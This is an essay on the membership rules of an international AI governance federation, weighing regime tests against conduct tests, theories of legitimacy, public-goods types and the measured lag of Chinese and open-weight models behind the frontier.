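When Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to declare war on Germany in April 1917, he called for a lasting partnership of democratic nations and said that "no autocratic government could be trusted to keep faith within it". In the same speech he welcomed Russia, which had just overthrown the tsar, as a fit partner for a league of honour. The Bolsheviks took power there seven months later.

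The League of Nations, which Wilson helped to design, kept part of this idea. Under its Covenant, any "fully self-governing" state, dominion or colony could join if two-thirds of the Assembly agreed and it gave effective guarantees that it meant to keep its international obligations. Wilson, a former professor of politics, told the drafting commission that he could recognize a self-governing state when he saw one but still couldn't define it after trying for twenty years.

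In practice, the League of Nations took "fully self-governing" to mean something like independent. It rejected Liechtenstein in 1920 because the country had left some functions of a sovereign state to others, not because of how its people were governed. Even independence wasn't a strict requirement, since British-ruled India was a founding member. Fascist Italy remained a member until 1937. The League admitted the Soviet Union in 1934 and expelled it in 1939 for attacking Finland. The United States, the republic that had done most to found the League, never joined.

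The United Nations dropped self-government as a condition of membership. Its Charter opens membership to "peace-loving states" that accept its obligations and that the organisation judges able and willing to carry them out. The wording sets a test of conduct, but the Security Council must recommend each new member, so any of its five permanent members can block an applicant. The International Court of Justice advised in 1948 that states may not add their own conditions when they vote on admission, such as insisting that another country be admitted at the same time. In 1955 they broke a long deadlock by doing more or less that, admitting sixteen countries in one package. One was Franco's Spain, which the General Assembly had recommended excluding in 1946 because of its regime.

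The UN has 193 members, including nearly every generally recognised state that wants a seat. Taiwan is not a member because most governments don't recognise it as a state, although it would pass almost any regime test and nobody accuses it of threatening its neighbours. An AI federation that copied the UN's rule would include China but probably leave out Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A federation that used a strict regime test would admit Taiwan but exclude China.

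The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has the most demanding rule of the three. Every member must accept the rule of law and guarantee human rights to everyone within its jurisdiction, and the preamble to its Statute ties both to "genuine democracy". When Russia applied in the 1990s, lawyers appointed by the Council's parliamentary assembly reported that its legal order did not meet the Council's standards, and the war in Chechnya interrupted the application. Supporters argued that Russia was more likely to reform as a member, and the Council admitted it in February 1996 on the basis of a long list of promises. Russia never fulfilled one of these, which was to ratify the protocol abolishing the death penalty within three years.

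The Council had admitted Russia on a generous reading of a regime test, and Russia kept its membership over the next quarter of a century as it became steadily less democratic. The Council expelled it in March 2022 for the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which had begun three weeks earlier.

Greece is one counterexample. Its military government left the Council in 1969, just before a vote that would probably have suspended it, and the country returned in 1974 after the junta fell. So an organisation can enforce a regime test, at least against a small country after an obvious coup. Enforcing one against a country in slow decline is harder. Nord and colleagues now classify eight of the Council's 46 members as electoral autocracies, including Hungary, Serbia, Türkiye and Azerbaijan, although Albania and Bosnia and Herzegovina are borderline cases.

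### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council has also produced a treaty on AI, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the European Union and several smaller European states signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. A signature alone doesn't bind a state. The convention takes effect after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council.

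Despite its title, the convention has no regime test. The Council's members, the European Union and the eleven other states that helped draft the text may all sign. Once the convention is in force, the Council can invite further states if all the existing parties agree. Georgia signed on the first day, although Nord and colleagues class it as an electoral autocracy. The Holy See may sign because it took part in the drafting, even though the Pope holds full legislative, executive and judicial power in the Vatican, a clear case of despotism in Kant's sense. But South Korea, a liberal democracy and a major maker of chips, has to wait for an invitation.

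The convention instead puts its political standards into the obligations. Parties must take measures to protect human rights and democratic processes from harmful uses of AI. An authoritarian government could apply for an invitation, but it would be promising to protect rights and processes that it suppresses at home. That may keep most such governments away without anyone having to rule on their constitutions. The convention might equally attract a few that are used to signing human rights treaties and ignoring them.

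The convention would also do little about the dangers that an AI federation is supposed to limit. It excludes national defence and doesn't require parties to apply it to activities that protect national security. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory could train a very dangerous model, or an army could deploy one, largely outside the convention's scope. States may find it easier to agree on shared values when the treaty doesn't cover their armed forces, so the list of signatories is weak evidence of who would join a stricter regime.

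### Who decides whether a state has passed

Members can apply a regime test before a state has done any harm. Much of the evidence is public, and a government can't easily fake years of free elections and independent courts. But the test only predicts behaviour, and a well-governed republic could still break a limit on AI if it thought the stakes were high enough. A conduct test is based on the behaviour itself, but the evidence tends to come late, which is serious if the forbidden act is training a system that nobody can safely contain.

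In the League, the UN and the Council of Europe, the governments of existing members decided which states qualified. They admitted states they wanted as members and overlooked much about how those states were governed. The two expulsions, of the Soviet Union from the League in 1939 and of Russia from the Council of Europe in 2022, both followed invasions. Two cases aren't many, but they suggest that governments are much more willing to act together against a member that attacks a neighbour than against one that mistreats its own people.

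Using an index to decide which states count as republican would make the decisions more consistent. It would also give researchers at V-Dem in Gothenburg or Freedom House in Washington control over seats in an international body, and excluded governments would object. When Freedom House lowered India's rating to Partly Free in 2021, the Indian government called the report "misleading, incorrect and misplaced", even though little depended on the rating. If membership in an AI federation had depended on it, India would have had a strong reason to put pressure on the researchers.

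A conduct test has a similar problem, since Kant's league has no court to apply it. Under the UN Charter, expelling a member requires a recommendation from the Security Council, so a permanent member can veto its own expulsion. But the problem is easier to reduce with a conduct test, because a charter can name the acts that count, such as refusing an agreed inspection. Members would still argue about whether a state had refused, but that question is narrower than whether the state is still a republic.

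## Whether authoritarian members weaken a federation's legitimacy

A regime test is hard to apply fairly, but governments might still want one if authoritarian members would do the federation real harm. Critics usually worry about its legitimacy, which is its right to make rules and have others obey or respect them. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish this right from the widespread belief that an institution has it (Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*). The argument for exclusion is about the right, so it could succeed even if most people were happy with a mixed federation. It has five steps:

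1. An international body gets its authority from the consent of its members.
2. A government's consent binds its people only if the government represents them.
3. Authoritarian governments don't represent their people.
4. So an authoritarian government's vote adds no authority to the body's rules.
5. Such votes taint any rule that depends on them, so the body should exclude these governments.

The last step needs further support, because a vote that adds no authority could be harmless. Whether it is depends on how the federation makes decisions. Suppose 30 democracies and 20 authoritarian states vote by simple majority. Six democracies and all the authoritarian states could pass a rule on AI over the objections of the other 24 democracies, whose citizens would have to live under it. That rule does look tainted. If every member had to agree, the authoritarian states could impose nothing, though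 any one of them could block a rule that everyone else wanted. In Kant's league, a state has to keep only the commitments it has accepted, so authoritarian members could do much less damage.

### What a government's consent is for

The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends something close to the first two steps. He starts from the idea that people should have an equal say in the arrangements they live under. International bodies don't answer directly to ordinary people, and Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, expects this to continue for some time. Some states do answer to their people, so state consent is for now the main way people can have a say in international law. The consenting states must therefore be "highly representative", because a government that ignores its people doesn't give them a say when it consents.

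Christiano mentions this condition only for completeness, because his article is about fair bargaining between rich and poor countries. On his account, China's consent would carry little or no authority from the Chinese people. But excluding China does not follow from this, and other parts of his theory count against it.

Christiano thinks no state may ignore certain aims, such as international security and avoiding environmental catastrophe, because states can achieve them only by cooperating widely. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, Christiano (2016) argues that a state may turn down an agreement in good faith, for instance because it doubts the plan will work, if it proposes a feasible alternative. It may not refuse in order to free-ride on the efforts of others, or because of a belief that 97 per cent of well-informed scientists think is wrong. If it does,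 other states may pressure it to join, and perhaps even coerce it.

AI isn't on Christiano's list of aims, though international security presumably covers the worst accidents and attacks. If so, China has a duty to cooperate that doesn't depend on how its government came to power. But the democracies have a similar duty. Christiano says it is unreasonable for a group of states to insist on their own association if the lack of coordination would plainly undermine one of these aims. He compares this to drivers adopting their own rules of the road, which might be better if everyone used them but would cause havoc if only some people did. A federation of democracies would be open to this objection if its limits were useless without China.

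At present, neither side could make this argument very forcefully. Researchers disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and about what to do, far more than climate scientists disagree about whether people are warming the planet. Governments can therefore still refuse in good faith.

### Whether representation requires elections

The Chinese government says it does represent its people, through a "whole-process people's democracy" in which officials consult the public between elections as well as during them. Surveys also find that most Chinese people say they are satisfied with the central government. But even if they all answered candidly, their satisfaction would show only that they accept their government, not that they can change its decisions or replace it.

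John Rawls gives a more careful reason to doubt that only elected governments can represent a people. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), a book about the principles liberal societies should follow in foreign policy, he concludes that they should treat "decent hierarchical peoples" as equal members in good standing. These are the peaceful but illiberal societies that Cavallar would admit to Kant's federation. The laws of decent peoples secure basic human rights, including subsistence, personal property, and freedom from slavery and forced labour. Their citizens don't vote as equals, but they belong to groups that the government must consult, and they may dissent at some stage and receive a serious reply. In Kazanistan, Rawls's imaginary example, only Muslims may hold the highest offices, but people of other religions may practise freely.

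So Rawls agrees that a government must represent its people, but doesn't think it needs to be a democracy to do so. Many liberals think this tolerates too much. Kok-Chor Tan argued in *Liberal Toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples* (1998), written about an earlier version of the theory, that Rawls is inconsistent. A liberal society tolerates citizens with illiberal beliefs but doesn't let them set up an illiberal government over everyone else, yet Rawls tolerates such governments abroad. Rawls replies that decent peoples can reform themselves, and that refusing them respect would cause bitterness. This is a good reason to treat Kazanistan's government courteously, but it is less clear how it helps a citizen there who wants to vote.

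China probably isn't a decent people by Rawls's standard. It has fought no full-scale war since 1979, though it claims the right to take Taiwan by force. It has many consultative bodies, but they allow very little organised dissent. Human rights are the hardest condition for it to meet. In 2022, the UN's human rights office reported that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity, which the Chinese government denies. If the detention does amount to such crimes, China would be an outlaw state, which liberal and decent peoples have no duty to tolerate. It wouldn't qualify even as what Rawls calls a "benevolent absolutism", which respects human rights but gives its people no meaningful part in politics.

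Rawls doesn't count an outlaw state as an equal in his society of peoples, but this doesn't quite settle the matter of membership, because he doesn't demand that every organisation expel it. He suggests that liberal and decent peoples work out a common policy towards such states, which they can do within institutions such as the United Nations or in separate alliances.

Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, would also deny that China's government can speak for its people, but for different reasons. His republicanism, which differs from Kant's, holds that people are free when nobody dominates them. Someone dominates you if he can interfere in your choices as he pleases, even if he is kind and never does. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit wants a world in which states don't dominate their own people and no foreign state, international agency or company dominates them either. In *A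 Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), he asks states that already represent their citizens to protect one another from domination and to help other peoples gain governments of the same kind, so far as that does any good.

On this view, the Chinese government has no standing to complain that a federation of democracies dominates it, because only a representative state can make that complaint. *The Domination of States* (2016) replies that whoever dominates a state, representative or not, also dominates its people, at least in their power to constitute their own political order. This seems right. If foreign governments could dictate a country's AI laws, its people would still be unable to change those laws after overthrowing their dictator. Pettit is right that a dictator deserves no protection for his own sake, but the dictator's people have a reason to object when foreigners take over the state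 they hope to control one day.

### Authority that doesn't come from the members

Buchanan and Keohane reject the argument's first step, that an international body gets its authority from its members' consent. They agree that a government which systematically violates its people's rights has no legitimacy to pass on. But they conclude that state consent was never a good basis for legitimacy, rather than that only the consent of states that respect rights should count. If an institution needed every state's consent to be legitimate, tyrannies could deny it legitimacy, however valuable it was.

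The consent of democracies matters more to them. They presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. They allow exceptions, such as when a democracy fighting an unjust war objects to a body set up to prevent such wars. They also think such consent isn't enough. A weak democracy may join an institution, such as the World Trade Organization, only because staying out would hurt it too much. Even in a strong democracy, voters have little control over what distant officials do in their name.

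Buchanan and Keohane would therefore judge an institution by what it does. It shouldn't persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights. It should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, follow its own procedures, and pursue the goals it professes. The better it meets these standards, the stronger its claim to legitimacy, and in unusual circumstances it may be legitimate even if it fails one of them. Outsiders often can't tell how well an institution is doing, so Buchanan and Keohane also expect it to release the necessary information and justify its decisions in public. Critics should be able to challenge its goals as well as its performance.

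By these standards, China's consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for the federation's legitimacy, and its membership doesn't automatically make the federation illegitimate. The presumption about democracies also suggests a way to address the problem of the 24 outvoted democracies in the earlier example. A federation could require that any binding rule have the support of most of its democratic members as well as a majority overall. Someone would still have to decide which members are democracies, but a state wrongly classified as undemocratic would lose only some voting power and would remain a member.

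Members can still discredit an institution. Buchanan and Keohane mention the UN Commission on Human Rights, which included notorious human rights abusers and had Libya as its chair in 2003. Governments were choosing abusers to run a body meant to protect human rights. Whether an AI federation would be in the same position depends on its mandate. If it only limited the training of dangerous systems and required members to report accidents, China's censorship would be bad but wouldn't contradict the federation's purpose. A democracy that concealed a forbidden training run would discredit such a federation more. If the federation also set standards for facial recognition or political surveillance, China's membership would be much more like Libya's.

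Publicity is probably a bigger problem than mandate. Independent researchers and journalists in China can't freely publish what they learn about their government's compliance, so outside critics would have less evidence. Buchanan and Keohane would treat a federation that persistently withheld such information as presumptively illegitimate. But every member, including republics, would want some secrecy, because details about dangerous AI systems could help people misuse them. The federation would have to say what it may keep secret and for how long, or members with something to hide could treat everything as a security matter.

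David Lefkowitz relies even less on consent. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016), he argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because they are useful, even if they are neither democratic nor the result of a free and fair agreement. They can be useful by helping people act on reasons they already have. For example, a laboratory already has reason not to cause a disaster, so the federation's limits have some authority over it if following them would prevent disaster more reliably than trusting its own judgement. On this view, an authoritarian member would weaken the federation's legitimacy only if it made the limits worse. The weakness of this approach is that people who disagree about which limits are useful will want a say in the decision, and a federation justified only by its usefulness can give them little reason to accept being left out.

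### The people whom exclusion would leave out

People in Shanghai would suffer from an AI disaster as much as people in Tokyo. If people should have some say in decisions that endanger them, then China's 1.4 billion people have a claim to be heard by the federation, however their government treats them. For now, international bodies hear from people mainly through their states. Excluding China would close even this indirect channel, and in effect penalize its people for being ignored by their government.

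Democracies can't be relied on to represent everyone else. Buchanan and Keohane point out that they tend to be richer than other states, so an institution that answers only to them may harm the world's poorest people. Álvarez, in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, criticises Christiano for paying too little attention to what international legitimacy requires of national democracies. Christiano takes the objection to be that democracies are biased towards their own citizens. He admits that rich democracies have failed badly on development aid, carbon emissions and farm subsidies. But he doubts that they must always fail, since voters can care about foreigners, as many opponents of the Vietnam War did.

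The argument also needs a limit, because almost every national decision affects some foreigners. Lefkowitz agrees with Christiano that people don't gain a right to a worldwide vote merely by being affected. He thinks states aren't yet so interdependent that justice between their citizens requires a common legal order that takes away much of the states' sovereignty. AI may be an exception if a single laboratory could harm everyone, but this would justify common rules only for the systems that could do such harm, and most uses of AI would remain a national matter.

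Whether an authoritarian government's seat gives its people any voice depends on the subject. A dictator doesn't want a runaway AI system or an engineered epidemic in his capital any more than his subjects do, so on those matters his delegates may argue for roughly what his subjects would want. On surveillance and censorship, his delegates would argue against his subjects' interests. The federation could listen to exiles and independent scientists without admitting the government, but they would know less than the government about what happens inside the country's laboratories and couldn't commit those laboratories to anything.

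Another complaint is that an exclusive federation would dominate the states it leaves out. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, use Pettit's idea of domination to criticise how a few powers regulate AI. The United States has a market-driven approach, the European Union bases its rules on rights, and China aims at social control. Poorer countries end up with technology and regulations they had no part in designing. Gwagwa and Mollema propose seeking worldwide consensus on the main benefits and harms of AI and on how to coordinate standards. They count China among the powers doing the imposing, so their argument doesn't defend it, and they also fear that without consensus, authoritarian powers could capture regulation. But many of the countries that a strict regime test leaves out would be poor, and the complaint would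 be fair in their case.

Whether the federation dominated outsiders would depend on how it treated them. If its members limited only their own laboratories, it would dominate nobody. A member could also refuse to sell advanced chips to a country it distrusted, since no state has a right to buy whatever it likes. It would be different if the members jointly controlled something every economy needed and supplied it only to countries that obeyed their whole code of rules. Those countries could formally refuse but would have little choice. Kleingeld finds a related worry in Kant. If strong states could force others into a federation with coercive powers, the strongest would set its terms, and there is no reason to assume the strongest states are the most just.

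### Whether sovereign equality belongs to governments or to peoples

China's case for inclusion relies on sovereign equality, the principle that all states have the same standing in international law. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) holds that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or "social system". The last phrase rules out excluding states because of their regime type. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which a mostly Chinese group produced with a co-lead from Cambridge, calls for a broadly representative system centred on the UN, on the grounds that AI's risks cross borders and no country can remain unaffected. It also criticises export controls as a product of zero-sum thinking.

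Many developing countries, including democracies, also appeal to sovereign equality as protection against powerful states, because they don't want to live under rules written in Washington, Brussels or Beijing. China applies the principle rather selectively, since its permanent seat and veto on the UN Security Council are a large exception to it. But that doesn't refute the principle, and countries without a veto can appeal to it more consistently.

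The UN Charter speaks of the sovereign equality of its members, which are states, yet it opens with "We the peoples", so it isn't obvious whose equality this is. Disputes over who may speak for a state show that the equality belongs to the state, and that a government exercises it only for as long as others accept its right to do so. In 1971, the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing and removed the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek, who had governed from Taiwan since losing the civil war. China remained a founding member throughout. In 1974, the Assembly refused to let the apartheid government's delegation take part, but South Africa kept its membership, and a new delegation took up the seat twenty years later.

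Kant would go further, since on Kleingeld's reading he bases a state's rights on those of its people. Sovereign equality then belongs ultimately to peoples, and governments hold it on their behalf. China's government can therefore invoke it against foreigners who want to write China's laws, but not to silence criticism of how it treats its own people.

Sovereign equality also doesn't oblige a federation of democracies to admit other states, though it does forbid the federation to bind them without their consent. States have long formed alliances and trade blocs with partners of their choice without denying that other states are their legal equals.

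### Dealing with a government without endorsing it

Much of this dispute conflates recognising a government as just with making a binding agreement with it. Recognising it as just means approving of how it rules its people, whereas an agreement is an exchange of commitments about a particular matter, which a state can make even with a government it despises. In 1963, for example, the United States didn't recognise East Germany as a state, but wanted as many countries as possible to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. The Partial Test Ban Treaty therefore had three depositaries, Washington, London and Moscow, and East Germany signed in Moscow. President Kennedy assured the Senate that sharing a treaty with such a regime didn't imply recognition of it.

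An agreement to limit AI development can bind a government that represents nobody. Christiano points out that consent creates duties to the other parties, much as a promise to meet someone for lunch creates a duty to turn up. If China's government promised not to train a certain kind of system, it would owe compliance to the states that limited their own laboratories in return. The Chinese people's duty to respect the limit might have to rest instead on the limit's usefulness.

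An authoritarian member's commitments become awkward if its government falls, because international law normally holds a new government to its predecessor's treaties. A democratic successor could fairly ask why it should keep promises made by people who had no right to speak for the country. It would have little cause to complain about a limit on dangerous systems that every member observed, but much more if the old rulers had given foreigners permanent control over the country's data centres in return for support. The other members therefore have a reason to keep agreements with authoritarian governments narrow and reciprocal.

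The federation itself also shouldn't have to be just to be legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes Rawls's view that institutions can be unjust but legitimate, because legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice. Buchanan and Keohane argue that supporting only just institutions would be self-defeating, since the world can't become more just without working institutions.

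Membership involves more than signing a treaty, because a member may vote on new rules, hold office and chair committees, and its rulers may present this at home as a sign of approval. If the federation only records commitments each state makes for itself, as Kant's league would, then admitting China is much like signing a treaty with it, and the argument from representation gives little reason to refuse. If the federation can make law for its members by majority vote, China's government would gain a share of power over citizens of other countries who have no way to hold it to account. Those citizens could reasonably object, even if they were willing to let their own governments sign agreements with Beijing.

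## How much of the world an AI agreement must cover

A federation with every right to make rules can still fail to prevent a disaster that starts in a country its rules don't reach. Its coverage is the share of the world's dangerous AI activity that falls under its rules, not the number of its members. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the G7 countries, seven rich democracies, had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, and about a hundred states had joined none. Few of those hundred could train a frontier system, so for some dangers their absence makes almost no difference. China's absence matters a lot for some dangers and very little for others.

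### Weakest links, total effort and single best efforts

Safety from a disaster that could reach anyone is a global public good. Every country benefits from it, one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's, and nobody can exclude the countries that did nothing to help. Each state is therefore tempted to leave the work to others. The economist Scott Barrett sorts such goods by how the efforts of different countries combine, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Barrett (2007) uses the same three types to organise his book *Why Cooperate?*:

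- **Weakest link.** Everyone gets only as much of the good as the country that does least provides. If a disease survives in one country, nobody has eradicated it.
- **Total effort.** Contributions add up, and it doesn't matter where they come from. Cutting greenhouse gases works this way, and a review of *Why Cooperate?* points out that the world can manage without the help of Monaco and Montenegro.
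- **Single best effort.** One country that does enough supplies everybody. Americans developed the polio vaccines for their own use, and the whole world now has them.

A rule that admits only republics does the most harm when a public good depends on the weakest link, the country that does the least to provide it. The World Health Organization eradicated smallpox during the Cold War, using Soviet vaccine as well as American money, and it had to eliminate the disease under every kind of government. A campaign open only to republics would have failed, however much they spent. Barrett puts the international aid for eradication at about $100 million and the savings at $1.35 billion a year.

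The last country to cooperate has different incentives with AI than it had with smallpox. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had a strong reason to finish, because it could then stop vaccinating. If every other country held back from building a dangerous but profitable AI system, the last one might have more reason than ever to build it.

### Sorting the dangers of AI

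A frontier system that escaped its developers' control could do damage far from where they trained it. Preventing this looks like a weakest-link good, since one careless developer is enough to cause the damage, but only countries with developers at or near the frontier can be the weak link. In *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, published in The Indian Express, an adviser on defence and technology policy calls China the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability. If so, an agreement between those two could cover nearly all of this danger for now, while one without China could cover only part of it.

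Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are closer to a pure weakest-link problem. Users can strip out the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies, so one release is enough to make a dangerous capability available everywhere. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so an agreement among republics to withhold dangerous ones would achieve little unless those companies did the same. The republics haven't fully dealt with the problem at home either. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly apply to certain closed models but not to open ones.

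Small groups could misuse a model from any country that failed to stop them. Barrett treats defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good for this reason. He expects countries to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. A country can limit damage without anyone else's agreement. Some defences resemble a single best effort, since a software company that repairs a flaw can protect its users worldwide.

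Those users have to receive the repair in time, though. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reported in October 2026 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned those fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

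An agreement to prevent accidents between armed forces needs to include only the states whose forces might meet. For example, a rule to stop drones near Taiwan from mistaking a ship's turn for an attack would be useless without China but would not need Portugal. Barrett also thinks two parties can enforce a bargain more easily than many can. Each can credibly threaten to stop complying if the other does, whereas a large group that suspends its own efforts punishes all its members along with the offender. The United States and China have accordingly agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, outside any federation.

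An agreement on governments' use of AI to watch and silence their own people needs wide coverage less than any other kind of AI agreement. Most of the harm stays inside the country, and only the government responsible could end it. Democracies can restrain their own police and refuse to sell surveillance tools abroad whether or not China does the same. A regime test for membership therefore makes the most sense for a body that writes surveillance standards.

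### Adding up separate risks

Suppose that several countries, or blocs of countries, could each cause a worldwide catastrophe. Call the probability that the first one does so in a given year *p*₁, the second *p*₂, and so on. If the risks are independent, the world gets through the year safely only if every one of them does, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

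Nobody knows the real probabilities. The figures in the table are invented, only to show how the formula behaves with two blocs, a federation of republics and a group of states it excludes. The last column assumes that nothing changes for twenty years.

| Situation | Republics' risk | Excluded bloc's risk | Total in one year | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2% | 2% | 3.96% | 55% |
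| Only the republics cut their risk | 0.2% | 2% | 2.2% | 36% |
| Both blocs cut their risk | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 8% |
| The republics cut theirs and the excluded bloc races | 0.2% | 3% | 3.2% | 48% |

In the table, the republics' effort alone removes almost half the danger, whereas it would achieve nothing if loss of control were a pure weakest-link problem. When the probabilities are small, the total is close to their sum, so preventing these catastrophes is at first more like a total-effort problem. It becomes more like a weakest-link problem as the republics improve. Once the republics' risk has fallen to 0.2 per cent, the excluded bloc accounts for about nine-tenths of what remains, and further care in the republics cannot bring the total below 2 per cent.

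An exclusive federation could make the excluded bloc more dangerous. Barrett describes a similar effect in environmental policy. When some countries reduce their pollution, their industries become more expensive and production moves to countries that haven't reduced theirs. Researchers, investors and customers might likewise leave laboratories that accept limits for laboratories that don't. With these figures, though, the excluded bloc's risk would have to rise from 2 per cent to about 3.8 per cent before the republics' agreement left the world worse off than no agreement. So an exclusive federation could easily be worth having and still be much worse than one that both blocs joined and obeyed.

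Many small risks can also add up. If each bloc cut its risk to 0.2 per cent but ten other states each ran a risk of 0.1 per cent, the total would be 1.4 per cent, mostly from states that each looked too minor to invite.

Real risks aren't independent, since laboratories in different countries use similar methods and could share the same undiscovered flaw. If two blocs each have a 2 per cent risk and would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total risk is 2 per cent, not the 3.96 per cent the formula gives. The formula also counts every catastrophe as equally bad and leaves out what the members give up by being careful, including influence over how the technology develops.

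It also leaves out help given to outsiders. If researchers in the republics published a reliable way to control advanced systems, the excluded bloc might adopt it out of self-interest, and its risk would fall without any agreement. The method would be a "single best effort" public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) notes that leading states may provide some safety in this way simply because they benefit from it themselves. But it also warns that states may want to keep some of their safety research secret because it makes systems more capable, and that great powers acting without coordination can intensify a race.

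### How long the members can hold back

A federation that slows down its own laboratories has a limited time before an outsider catches up. Suppose the outsider is seven months behind and keeps improving at the frontier's previous pace. If the members stop, they lose their lead in seven months. If they slow by half, the outsider gains half a month each month, and the lead lasts 14 months. If they slow by a quarter, it lasts 28 months. A federation without China could therefore sustain a modest slowdown for years, but a complete halt only for about as long as China is behind.

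Several organisations have measured that lag. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index of capability. American companies have built every frontier model on this index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. In April, for instance, OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released the same week, scored 152. Open-weight and Chinese models overlap enough at the top to make the four-month figure relevant, though they aren't the same group.

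The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models AISI tested in 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technical beginner to expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best American models from February.

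AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such networks than tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so they were easier to attack than a well-protected company's network would be. By October, Epoch AI had tested the newer GLM-5.3 on its own cyber index and found a lag of six to seven months. The two methods differ, so this doesn't show the gap had widened again, but it is a reason not to assume the gap will keep shrinking.

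Other estimates are further apart. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3 jointly, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the American leaders. By contrast, according to Stanford University's AI Index, the gap between the two countries has "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that the index put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. A few per cent on a test can still take months to make up, so that lead is compatible with a lag of half a year.

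Common tests may understate how far the followers are behind. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that CAISI and Epoch both run models in simple standard setups instead of the coding tools that developers train them to use, so neither measures exactly what a model can do in practice.

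A lag of four to eight months seems a fair summary for 2026. If the members halted, their lead could last longer than that, because followers partly copy the leaders and would have less to copy, and because companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. But a federation of republics that planned to halt for several years would still be relying on China to halt as well.

### Whether a few allies could be enough

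The best argument for a narrow agreement is that very few countries can train a frontier system. Chesterman observes that a handful of companies make many of the important decisions about what to build and when to release it, while states keep considerable power over those companies and the inputs they need. A government can regulate a company on its own territory without a global treaty.

Chips are the most important of those inputs, and the United States and its partners control most of the supply. Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips in 2019, and South Korea had the rest, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. Manufacturers have since spread some of this production to other countries, but Taiwan still dominates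 it.

Computing power is also unevenly distributed. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity of the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15 per cent. They believed their list covered at most a fifth of the world's total, so the shares are rough.

This concentration helps with a problem Barrett sees in weakest-link goods. He thinks a treaty may be the wrong tool for them, because states are free to refuse it and a single refusal can defeat it. If training a dangerous system requires chips that a few allies make, those allies can reduce the number of states able to be the weak link, most obviously by restricting exports, without persuading each state to join an agreement.

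That works much better against a country with no frontier laboratories than against China, which already has them. In January 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which Epoch's index scores only slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used less than a tenth of the computing power used for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. OpenAI's large advantage in computing power gave it a lead of roughly six months. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, also attributes American companies' lead to their computing power but says that the gap narrowed dramatically in 2025. American chip restrictions may also have made one of the dangers worse, since DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Chinese firms responded to them by concentrating on open models.

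Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier systems within a year. AISI estimates that an attempt at its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the older American models it compared them to. Control over chips can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, giving defenders time to prepare, but it can't stop the spread once someone has published the weights.

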